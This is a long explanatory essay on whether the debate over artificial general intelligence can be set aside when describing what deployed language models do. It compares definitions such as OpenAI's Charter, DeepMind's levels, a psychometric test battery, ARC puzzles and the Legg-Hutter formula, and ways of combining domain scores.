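# Can the debate over artificial general intelligence be set aside when discussing what deployed language models can do?

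## What does it mean to set the AGI question aside?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested name for AI with broad abilities at or above human level. Researchers and companies disagree about which abilities count and how good they must be, so one expert may call a system AGI while another thinks it is nowhere close. The disagreement, which for decades was about machines nobody had built, is now about products on sale. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a sign that AGI had arrived or was about to. Someone who only wants to know whether such a product can reconcile a set of accounts may wonder whether they have to settle that disagreement first.

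The products are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Developers adjust these numbers using a huge amount of text until the network is good at predicting the next word. They usually then train it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. People use the model as part of a deployed system, which also includes the tools, instructions, safeguards and other software its provider has added. These additions can matter as much as the model. For example, a model that multiplies badly on its own may multiply very well when its software includes a calculator. A capability is therefore best understood here as what a system can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions, which makes "good at arithmetic" too vague to count as one.

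### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud described AI systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could do the work of a human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people at running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, because he thought the supply of people limited the scale of production and war.

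A few years later, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his circle came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were preparing a book of research papers provisionally titled "Real AI". He told MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this title was too provocative because narrow AI (AI for a single task) is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The finished book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), used the name for research that, unlike most AI research, explicitly aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term.

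The standard example of narrow AI at the time was Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that people took up the term "AGI" to get back to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI then, remembers it as a pejorative that divided the field into those doing serious work and everybody else. In both accounts, people used the term to draw a contrast with other work in AI. As long as each working system did only one thing, nobody had to decide how much breadth a system needed to count as AGI, or whether breadth without much skill would qualify.

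LLMs made the decision hard to avoid. They are as narrow as Deep Blue in one respect, because their basic training consists of a single task. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that a system with both can take on an open-ended set of requests. On that basis, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. Musser separates generality from level of ability, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Goertzel's generation used "general" as the opposite of "narrow", but many people now take "AGI" to mean "at least as good as a human" or even "far better". A system with great breadth but uneven skill would count as AGI in the first sense but not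 in the other two.

### Four ways of setting it aside

"Setting the question aside" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The mildest way to set the AGI question aside is to not use the term. An engineer who counts how many software bugs a model fixes and how many it introduces has no reason to mention AGI and does not need to explain leaving it out.

Using the term "AGI" without defining it is different from setting the question aside, though it can look just as modest. A writer who says that a model "brings AGI closer" without defining AGI is still making a claim about it, but leaves each reader to fill in the meaning. Two readers may agree with the sentence while one pictures a machine that can hold a conversation about anything and the other pictures the end of office work.

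Bracketing the AGI question means suspending judgement on whether a system is AGI while studying something else about it. Someone who does this may have a firm opinion on the question and think it important, but is committed only to the view that the study does not depend on the answer. That view can be mistaken. A rough way to check it is to imagine learning for certain that the system is AGI, on any definition, and ask whether any of the study's measurements or conclusions would have to change. A count of fixed bugs would not, but it is much less clear whether a forecast of how many programmers a firm will employ in five years would.

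Dropping the term is a proposal that everyone stop saying "AGI". It needs its own defence, namely that the word causes more confusion than it prevents, even among people who study what it is supposed to name. A researcher can set the AGI question aside in their daily work and still want to keep the word for other occasions. People could also stop using the word and continue the same argument using the term "human-level AI".

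### What a system does, what it will do elsewhere, what it is

How much someone loses by setting the AGI question aside depends on the claim they want to make. For example, reporting that a model passed the bar exam, the test that American lawyers sit before they can practise, is a claim about what the system does. Anyone with the answer sheets can check that the model received those questions under the stated conditions and that its answers earned the reported mark.

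Saying that a model could advise a client because of its exam score is a claim about what it will do outside the exam. That inference is fairly safe for a human candidate. Mitchell warns in Scientific American that it is not safe for a machine, because popular tests of this sort fail to distinguish a system that reproduces its training data from one that can handle something new. A machine may match a person's exam score without having the other abilities that usually go with that score in people.

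Someone who calls a language model generally intelligent, or AGI, is making a claim about what the model is. Sometimes this is only shorthand for a long list of predictions about its performance, but the speaker may also mean more, for instance that the model understands the law roughly as a lawyer does, or that it belongs in the same category as human minds.

Setting the AGI question aside means discussing what a system does without claiming that it is or isn't AGI. Claims about what the system will do in other settings are harder to classify, because people's reasons for expecting a skill to carry over often include some idea of what produced it.

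### The elimination test

If people who argue about AGI disagree only about what the term means, nothing is lost by setting the argument aside. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to tell whether a dispute is verbal, by which he means that it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression. In his opening case, taken from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. Some bystanders argue over whether the man has gone round the squirrel, though they agree about every movement both have made.

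Chalmers's procedure, which he calls the method of elimination, goes like this:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with its undisputed synonyms.
2. Using the words that remain, look for a sentence on which the parties still disagree in substance, and which forms part of the original dispute. Roughly, if they came to agree on this sentence, they would come to agree on the original one too.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there is none, the dispute was (with one exception) wholly verbal.

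A remaining disagreement about how people should use the word does not count at the second step, because it is still about language.

Suppose Ruth and Imran disagree about whether their new office has a kitchen. Ruth thinks it does. They each describe the room without using "kitchen" or "kitchenette", and both describe a sink, a fridge, a kettle and a steel counter, with nothing to cook on. Neither expects to find anything there that would surprise the other, so their dispute was verbal. If Ruth instead believed there was a hob under the steel counter top and Imran did not, their descriptions would differ, and they could settle the dispute by lifting the top. But suppose there is no hob, they agree on every fact about the room, and the lease sets a higher rent for offices with a kitchen. They still have to decide whether the word applies, because it affects the rent. Chalmers makes the same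 allowance for laws and contracts, and for words like "torture", where a community's decision to apply the word changes how people regard the act.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had given similar advice more informally in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after the party game in which players describe a word without saying it. He was especially interested in false agreement. If a group of futurists is asked whether artificial intelligence will exist in thirty years, he suggested, at least half will say yes and think they agree. If they have to describe what they expect to see without using the phrase, they may well find that they disagree. Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word to replace the forbidden one, and wants descriptions of outward behaviour and inner mechanism, whereas Chalmers allows new labels with subscripts. Two people arguing about freedom can then discuss freedom₁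 and freedom₂ separately and see whether they disagree about either. For AGI the subscripts are probably more convenient, as long as everyone remembers what each one means.

Two people who have used the same model may disagree about whether it is AGI. If one means a system that can handle tasks nobody trained it for, the other means one that can do any desk job without supervision, and both think the model meets the first standard but not the second, then by this test they don't disagree about the model. But if one expects it to pick up an unfamiliar job from a month's instruction and the other expects it to fail, they have a real disagreement about what the system will do elsewhere, which an employer could test without mentioning AGI. Chalmers is explicit that the verdict applies to a particular pair of disputants with their particular background of agreement. The test can therefore show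 that a particular exchange about AGI is verbal, but not that the whole debate is.

The exception in the third step is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only moral word were "good", people who barred that word could not state their moral disagreements, even though those disagreements might be real. He thinks such cases are rare in a language like English and arise only for especially primitive concepts. AGI does not seem to be one, since Gubrud explained what he meant in other terms. The case of "intelligence" is less clear. One person's failure to rephrase a claim is also weak evidence that the claim was empty, since they may be bad at rephrasing. Diagnosing a dispute as merely verbal therefore calls for some care, because the usual view, as Cohnitz (2020) puts it in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, is that a dispute that really is merely verbal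 should be declared over.

### Turing's replacement and the "sparks" of GPT-4

AI research has set aside a question like this before. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) raised the question of whether machines can think and replaced it within a paragraph. He wrote that a proper treatment should begin by defining "machine" and "think", but that if common usage fixes what those words mean, the way to answer the question would be an opinion poll, which he found absurd. He proposed another question that he considered closely related and much less ambiguous. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. The new question is whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would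 have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he conceded that nobody could abandon it altogether, since opinions would differ on whether his substitute was appropriate. He then worked through the objections one at a time. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, for example, had declared that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Taken strictly, no typed conversation could meet that standard. Turing also granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is so unlike human thought that the machine loses the game. He would therefore have learned something from a pass but little from a failure. His substitution gave researchers a result they could look for, though they could still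 disagree about whether it was a good stand-in for thinking. Replacing the word "AGI" with a test has the same benefit and leaves the same kind of disagreement.

In 2023 the order was reversed, and researchers applied the old term to a model that already existed. As Scientific American recounts, a team at Microsoft declared that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that year, showed "sparks of AGI". Others described LLMs of the same period differently. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that AGI had arrived. A Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a graded scale and rated ChatGPT "emerging AGI", meaning that it was at least equal to an unskilled human on a wide range of nonphysical tasks. The psychologist Alison Gopnik called AGI "a very good marketing slogan" and denied that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people.

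Very little of this dispute depends on what the models had produced. Without the term "AGI", Agüera y Arcas and the DeepMind group seem to be describing much the same thing, a system with broad abilities and modest skill. But part of the dispute was substantive. Mitchell's worry that a high score might reflect memorised text concerns how a model will cope with unfamiliar problems, and she can state it without the term. Gopnik's case also rests on the empirical claim that cognitive abilities can work against one another, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but plan badly.

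### Jagged capabilities

People judge the same model so differently partly because its abilities are uneven. It exceeds experts on some tasks and fails on others that people find easy. Human abilities are more even, at least on tests. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, a pattern that many psychologists attribute to a single underlying "g factor". Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist, is among those who dispute that explanation. He thinks the tests mostly measure what a culture currently values and teaches. Because people were the only example of general intelligence, it was natural to assume that a machine with some of our abilities would soon have the rest. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, as if these were similar kinds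 of achievement.

Computers could do difficult mathematics long before robots could reliably fold laundry or turn a doorknob, a pattern known since 1988 as Moravec's paradox. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. They no longer covered physical tasks such as greasing a car, which Minsky had included. Human abilities are also a poor guide to how language relates to reasoning in LLMs. As Musser notes, people with brain damage can lose their speech and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas finds no clean separation between language and reasoning in LLMs. Gubrud expected such differences in 1997, when he wrote that AI would be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

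When an AI system's abilities are uneven, people can agree on how well it performs and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Suppose two systems are tested on coding, legal research and learning a new job from experience, and a competent person would score 100 on each. One system scores 115, 120 and 125, and the other scores 180, 150 and 30. Both average 120, so both are AGI if the definition requires human-level performance on average. If it requires human level on every ability, only the first system qualifies, because the second scores 30 on learning a new job. Whether the second system is AGI therefore depends entirely on the definition. For even systems, the choice between these definitions hardly ever matters, and for a long time nobody had much reason to make it.

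## What do the competing definitions of AGI measure?

Six definitions of AGI recur in arguments about language models, and they set different requirements. These include doing most paid work, performing well on a wide range of tasks, having the full set of human mental abilities, learning new skills quickly, and succeeding in any environment. Some of the definitions come with a measurement and a result for a particular model, while others come with neither.

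### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. This promise depends on the definition, but the Charter contains no test for whether a system meets it and does not judge whether any model does.

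Anyone applying the definition would first have to decide whether to measure "most" by hours, wages or something else. Suppose a system outperforms people at tasks that take up 60 per cent of a country's working hours but earn only 45 per cent of its wages. That is most of the work by hours but not by wages. The wage share could also change while the system stayed the same, since a task that machines do cheaply tends to fall in price.

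The main objection, from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) in *Position: Levels of AGI*, is that a system has to be in use before it produces any economic value. A law against AI doctors would stop a model from earning anything in medicine without making it any worse at diagnosis. They would rather ask whether a system could replace labour than whether it has. That fixes the definition but makes it harder to apply, because economists already count wages and hours, whereas somebody has to design a test for work that a machine merely could do.

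Morris and colleagues also doubt that economic value captures everything people mean by intelligence, and give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) add that a product such as the iPhone can be valuable without being intelligent. That is a good argument against measuring AGI by profit, which OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered, but not against the Charter's definition, because an iPhone does not outperform anyone at most work. OpenAI itself now talks about AGI less. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year give less room to AGI and more to questions of power.

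### Depth and breadth

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions before offering their own. They rate a system separately on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They class systems as either narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its overall level is the one it reaches on most of those tasks.

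In September 2023 the team used these levels to rate ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2. It judged them Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right, so it rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level the team thought closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

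The percentiles are more demanding than they look, because they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. A system at the 50th percentile of Welsh translators, tax accountants and chess players would beat almost everyone across the three skills combined, since hardly anyone has all three. So even a Competent AGI would have a wider range of skills than any single person. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as this level and accepts that the first AGI will therefore already be superhuman at many tasks.

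The scale is useful partly because rival definitions of AGI can be placed on it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that AGI had already arrived. Morris and colleagues put that claim at the Emerging level and the definition in OpenAI's Charter nearer to Virtuoso. Someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who thinks it is years away may therefore agree about where every existing model belongs on the scale.

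But the team did not list the tasks that "most tasks" refers to. It concedes that its example ratings are approximate and that unambiguous ones would need a standard set of tasks. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel raise a different objection, reported in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that the scale treats generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they propose five degrees of generality, the fourth being success across the majority of human cognitive domains. Defenders of the original scale could answer that the word "most" already accounts for breadth, but it only separates systems above the halfway line from those below it. A system that is Expert at 45 per cent of tasks and one that is Expert at 5 per cent both miss Expert AGI, and the scale does not record the difference between them.

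### A battery of psychological tests

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a list of tasks. They define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to specify what such an adult can do. The theory classifies human mental abilities, and psychologists developed it from more than a century of statistical work on test results. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped shape the theory, co-wrote the paper.

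The paper scores a system in ten domains, each worth 10 points, and counts it as AGI if it earns all 100. Each domain is divided into narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, gives 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. Many of the sample questions are easy for people. One asks for the missing letter in "do_r", and another asks for a summary of the ending of a novel draft that the user showed the system yesterday. The paper describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so that a developer cannot simply train on the answers. People are expected to do the grading by hand, so two graders may arrive at different totals.

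These were the scores in October 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
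| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

Neither model was AGI, and the authors thought a score of 100 unlikely within the following year. They were most troubled by the two zeros for memory storage. These models can use their training and the text of the current conversation, but they do not keep what they learn from one conversation to the next. Providers work around this by feeding in very long texts or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give an illusion of generality that breaks down when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

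One objection is that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the pattern behind the g factor, the tendency of abilities to go together, rather than a large collection of abilities. Krakauer (2026) explains this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and looks for the same pattern in language models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks (standard tests for AI), a single underlying factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, against 40 to 60 per cent in people. He concludes that, in strictly psychometric terms, AI models exhibit general intelligence. Two papers that draw on the same branch of psychology have thus reached opposite-sounding conclusions about much the same models.

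Krakauer's figure deserves some caution, because his samples are small and later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which would make scores rise together whatever the cause. When he split a similar set of tests by period, the factor's share fell from 92 per cent to 64 per cent for models released after September 2024, though there were only four of those. Still, his point about the word holds. Hendrycks and colleagues borrow the psychologists' list of abilities and ask whether a machine has them all, which is a sensible question but a different one. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an AI Frontiers article by two of the same researchers, defends their definition more modestly. It claims only to give an "apples-to-apples debate" somewhere to start, not to capture what everyone has in mind.

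### Learning from very little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, rather than how many it has. His definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. Suppose two programs with no built-in knowledge of a card game reach the same standard at it, one after 200 games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled at the game, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. As Krakauer summarises the argument, developers can make a system skilled by training it on enough data, without giving it any general capacity to reason.

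Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be that every shape touching the edge turns red. The system has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, and each has its own rule, so a system should not be able to rely on practice. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it measures learning efficiency only indirectly, and only as long as the puzzles are new to the system.

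In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a genuine advance in adapting to new tasks. He also wrote that passing the test does not amount to achieving AGI and that he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, after checking that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. In May 2025 the best score by an AI system was 3.0 per cent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) gives a score of about 18 per cent for the Pro version of GPT-5 later that year. By July 2026 ARC Prize was reporting a score of 92.5 per cent.

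ARC Prize considers a rise like this evidence that models have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules, but it does not consider a high score proof of AGI. Chollet has said that AGI will be here when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. No score on a fixed set of puzzles can establish that, and ARC Prize released a third, interactive test, ARC-AGI-3, before ARC-AGI-2 was close to exhausted.

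Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, suspect that in practice ARC is one more benchmark for companies to chase, with extra publicity. ARC Prize responds by keeping some puzzles private, publishing what each result cost, and releasing a new test when models catch up with the old one. Keeping puzzles private prevents a model from memorising answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles, which counts against the system under Chollet's own definition. A score of 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 shows a great deal of skill at the test, but judging how efficiently the system acquired that skill requires its training history, which companies rarely publish.

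The same success would also count for much less under the previous definition. Hendrycks and colleagues place ARC under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already scored 7 out of 10, so even a perfect result could add only 3 points to the model's total.

### Everything a human mind can do

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities humans have. In interviews in 2025 he said that existing models did not meet this definition, partly because they were so inconsistent, and guessed that one might in five to ten years. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at his company have since worked out how to measure something very close to this. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), they call a system with all human cognitive capabilities a "philosophical milestone". Their co-authors include Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel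 and also worked on the levels described above.

They list ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, need several of these at once. Their proposed procedure has three steps:

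1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that an independent party has checked.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of those people that the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles. The paper illustrates it with three imaginary systems but does not assess a real one, because good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. According to the paper, even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions, since no practical sample of people covers the whole range of human ability.

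At least half of the adults tested would also fail to beat the median on all ten faculties, because half of any sample falls below the median on any one of them. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would succeed, but they are related, so the real share would be higher. This doesn't refute the definition, because Hassabis is describing what humans can do collectively, but it does mean that most individuals don't reach "human-level" in this sense.

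A more serious worry is that some human faculties may not matter in a machine, which Burnell and colleagues admit is likely. But they hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Until someone tests this hypothesis, the list of ten is a reasonable proposal about which gaps matter.

### A formula with no humans in it

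Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had earlier tried to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn that into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- π (pi) is the agent, understood as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
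- μ (mu) is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It could be a game of noughts and crosses or a simulated city.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could in principle produce, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
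- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) is an instruction to add up the weighted rewards over every environment in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 13 bits has a weight of 1/8,192, so a perfect score in the first counts eight times as much as a perfect score in the second. An agent such as a chess program, which does well only in one complicated environment, earns almost no credit for it. *From AGI to ASI* describes the measure as average performance across all computable tasks, but the average is weighted heavily toward simple tasks.

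The formula cannot determine whether any model is AGI. Researchers can only approximate a model's score by sampling, because the set E is infinite and mathematicians have proved that no program can work out K for every environment. The formula also has no threshold, so it ranks agents without marking a point at which one becomes AGI. To set that point, *From AGI to ASI* has to return to comparison with humans, and it reserves "AGI" for roughly median human level.

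A further, technical objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the weights and can change which of two agents scores higher. The standard reply is that switching languages alters any program's minimum length by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two. But the weights depend exponentially on length, so a difference of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million, and the limit is little help in comparing two products. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object more broadly that the definition looks neutral but hides a judgement about which abilities are worth having. The weighting is explicit, but someone still had to decide that simple environments should count for more, and the mathematics does not show that success in them is what people care about.

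### What "human level" leaves open

Five of the six definitions compare machines with people or rely on tests designed around people. That comparison is hard to specify even for a single task. For example, a law firm that wants to know whether a system translates Korean contracts at human level would first have to define "human level".

The result depends first on which humans the firm compares the system with. Most British adults can't read Korean, so almost any output would be better than theirs. Fluent bilinguals are harder to beat, and professional legal translators harder still. Morris and colleagues would compare the system with adults who have the skill, while Burnell and colleagues would use their sample of the educated public. The essay *Keep the Future Human* uses several labels where others use one. It defines weak AGI as performing at the average human level, partial AGI as doing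 most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy, and full AGI as doing roughly all intellectual tasks autonomously at or beyond expert level. A system could therefore be weak AGI without being full AGI.

The firm's staff also advise clients and carry boxes to the archive. The two DeepMind groups do not require a robot's body, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities in the human model that are not among Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. A definition that requires a system to do "most" of the tasks on a list lets it fail at almost half of them, while one that requires "all" allows no failures.

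Burnell and colleagues want to test a system together with its built-in tools, because that is how people use it. They admit that this makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues are more critical of relying on search tools and long contexts. An assistant that saves notes about its users and looks them up the next day could therefore get credit for memory from Burnell and colleagues, while Hendrycks and colleagues could call the same behavior a contortion. It is also unclear whether a system has to notice that a task needs doing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the psychometric definition does not address this.

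Reliability can change the answer even when average quality stays the same. Suppose the system has a 98 per cent chance of translating each clause of a 20-clause contract correctly, independently of the others. The chance of a faultless translation is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. The system may therefore match a good translator on individual clauses and still make at least one error in about a third of such contracts. Burnell and colleagues warn that a model may also give very different results when it repeats the same task, so one good translation is weak evidence that the next will be good.

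Finally, the firm will care about time and money. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that takes six hours to fix a small bug is much less useful than one that takes a minute, but they leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, as a tenth of the total. OpenAI's Charter mentions neither speed nor cost, though an employer would presumably want to know both before agreeing that a machine had outperformed its staff.

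### How to combine the scores

Even people who agree on all of this, including the score in every domain, can disagree about whether a system is AGI, because they still have to choose how to combine the scores into one answer. Suppose a system scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0 because one score is 0. Its minimum is also 0. If the pass mark is 80, the system is AGI by the arithmetic mean but not by the other two measures.

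A small improvement also changes the result by different amounts under different rules. In the second row of this table, the tenth score rises from 0 to 10. The harmonic mean is 10 divided by the sum of one over each score, and counts as 0 if any score is 0.

| Tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 10 |

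With an arithmetic mean, raising a system's memory score from zero to ten points changes the overall score as much as a ten-point gain anywhere else. With a geometric mean, the same gain lifts the overall score from zero to most of the way to the maximum. Neither result seems quite right for a system that has gone from no memory to very little memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, and they point out that a system could score 90 per cent overall with nothing for memory storage, a kind of amnesia that the total hides. This weakness does not affect their yes-or-no verdict. No domain can score above its maximum, so the average reaches 100 per cent only when every domain reaches its maximum, and at that point all four rules agree. The choice of rule matters for statements like "57 per cent of the way to AGI", and for anyone who sets the pass mark below 100 per cent.

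Fourati has proposed a replacement for the average. He argues that it assumes strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another, whereas human abilities depend on each other and a complex system is often only as good as its worst part. His alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here n is the number of domains and each s is the score in one of them. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more a weak domain lowers the result. Fourati averages the score over every p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 (its total in an earlier version of Hendrycks's paper) to 24.

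Fourati's method handles zeros awkwardly. GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16 because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the overall score above 0. With ten domains and one zero, making that number a thousand times smaller would cut the 16 to 8, although nothing about GPT-5 would have changed. Using a geometric mean within a domain also gives odd results. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and none in the fifth, culture, so a geometric mean lowers its score from 80 per cent to 6. It's hard to believe that a system so well informed about science and history has almost no general knowledge.

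As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's score of 24 per cent is close to its ARC-AGI-2 scores, which were then between about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things. A model could raise its ARC-AGI-2 score from 18 to above 90 per cent without gaining any long-term memory. Fourati's criticism of the ordinary average doesn't depend on that match and is the stronger part of the paper.

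Choosing weights is another way of deciding the result in advance. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) divides its generality score equally between thinking and sensorimotor ability, so a system that thinks perfectly but has no body can get at most half the score. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing the ten percentiles without a total, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the profile of separate scores alongside their total. The profile is probably more useful for choosing a system for a particular job, since a firm that needs a translator can look at the language score and ignore the music score. Someone who has to decide whether a system is AGI still needs a rule for combining the ten numbers, and has to defend that rule separately from the scores.

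## How are deployed models studied without the term?

Researchers who test language models usually report something much narrower than whether a model is AGI. For example, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's own test setup, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task, and only to tasks similar to the ones AISI used.

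This is long-winded, but it contains all five parts of a complete capability claim:

- The system is Claude Sonnet 4.5 in AISI's harness. The same model might do better or worse with other tools and instructions.
- The population of tasks is the set of problems that resemble AISI's, which involve finding and exploiting security weaknesses in self-contained setups. The result says little about writing a security policy.
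- The conditions include the token limit, which AISI says understates what models can do.
- The comparison group is human experts. AISI timed them on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
- The criterion of success is solving the task, four times out of five.

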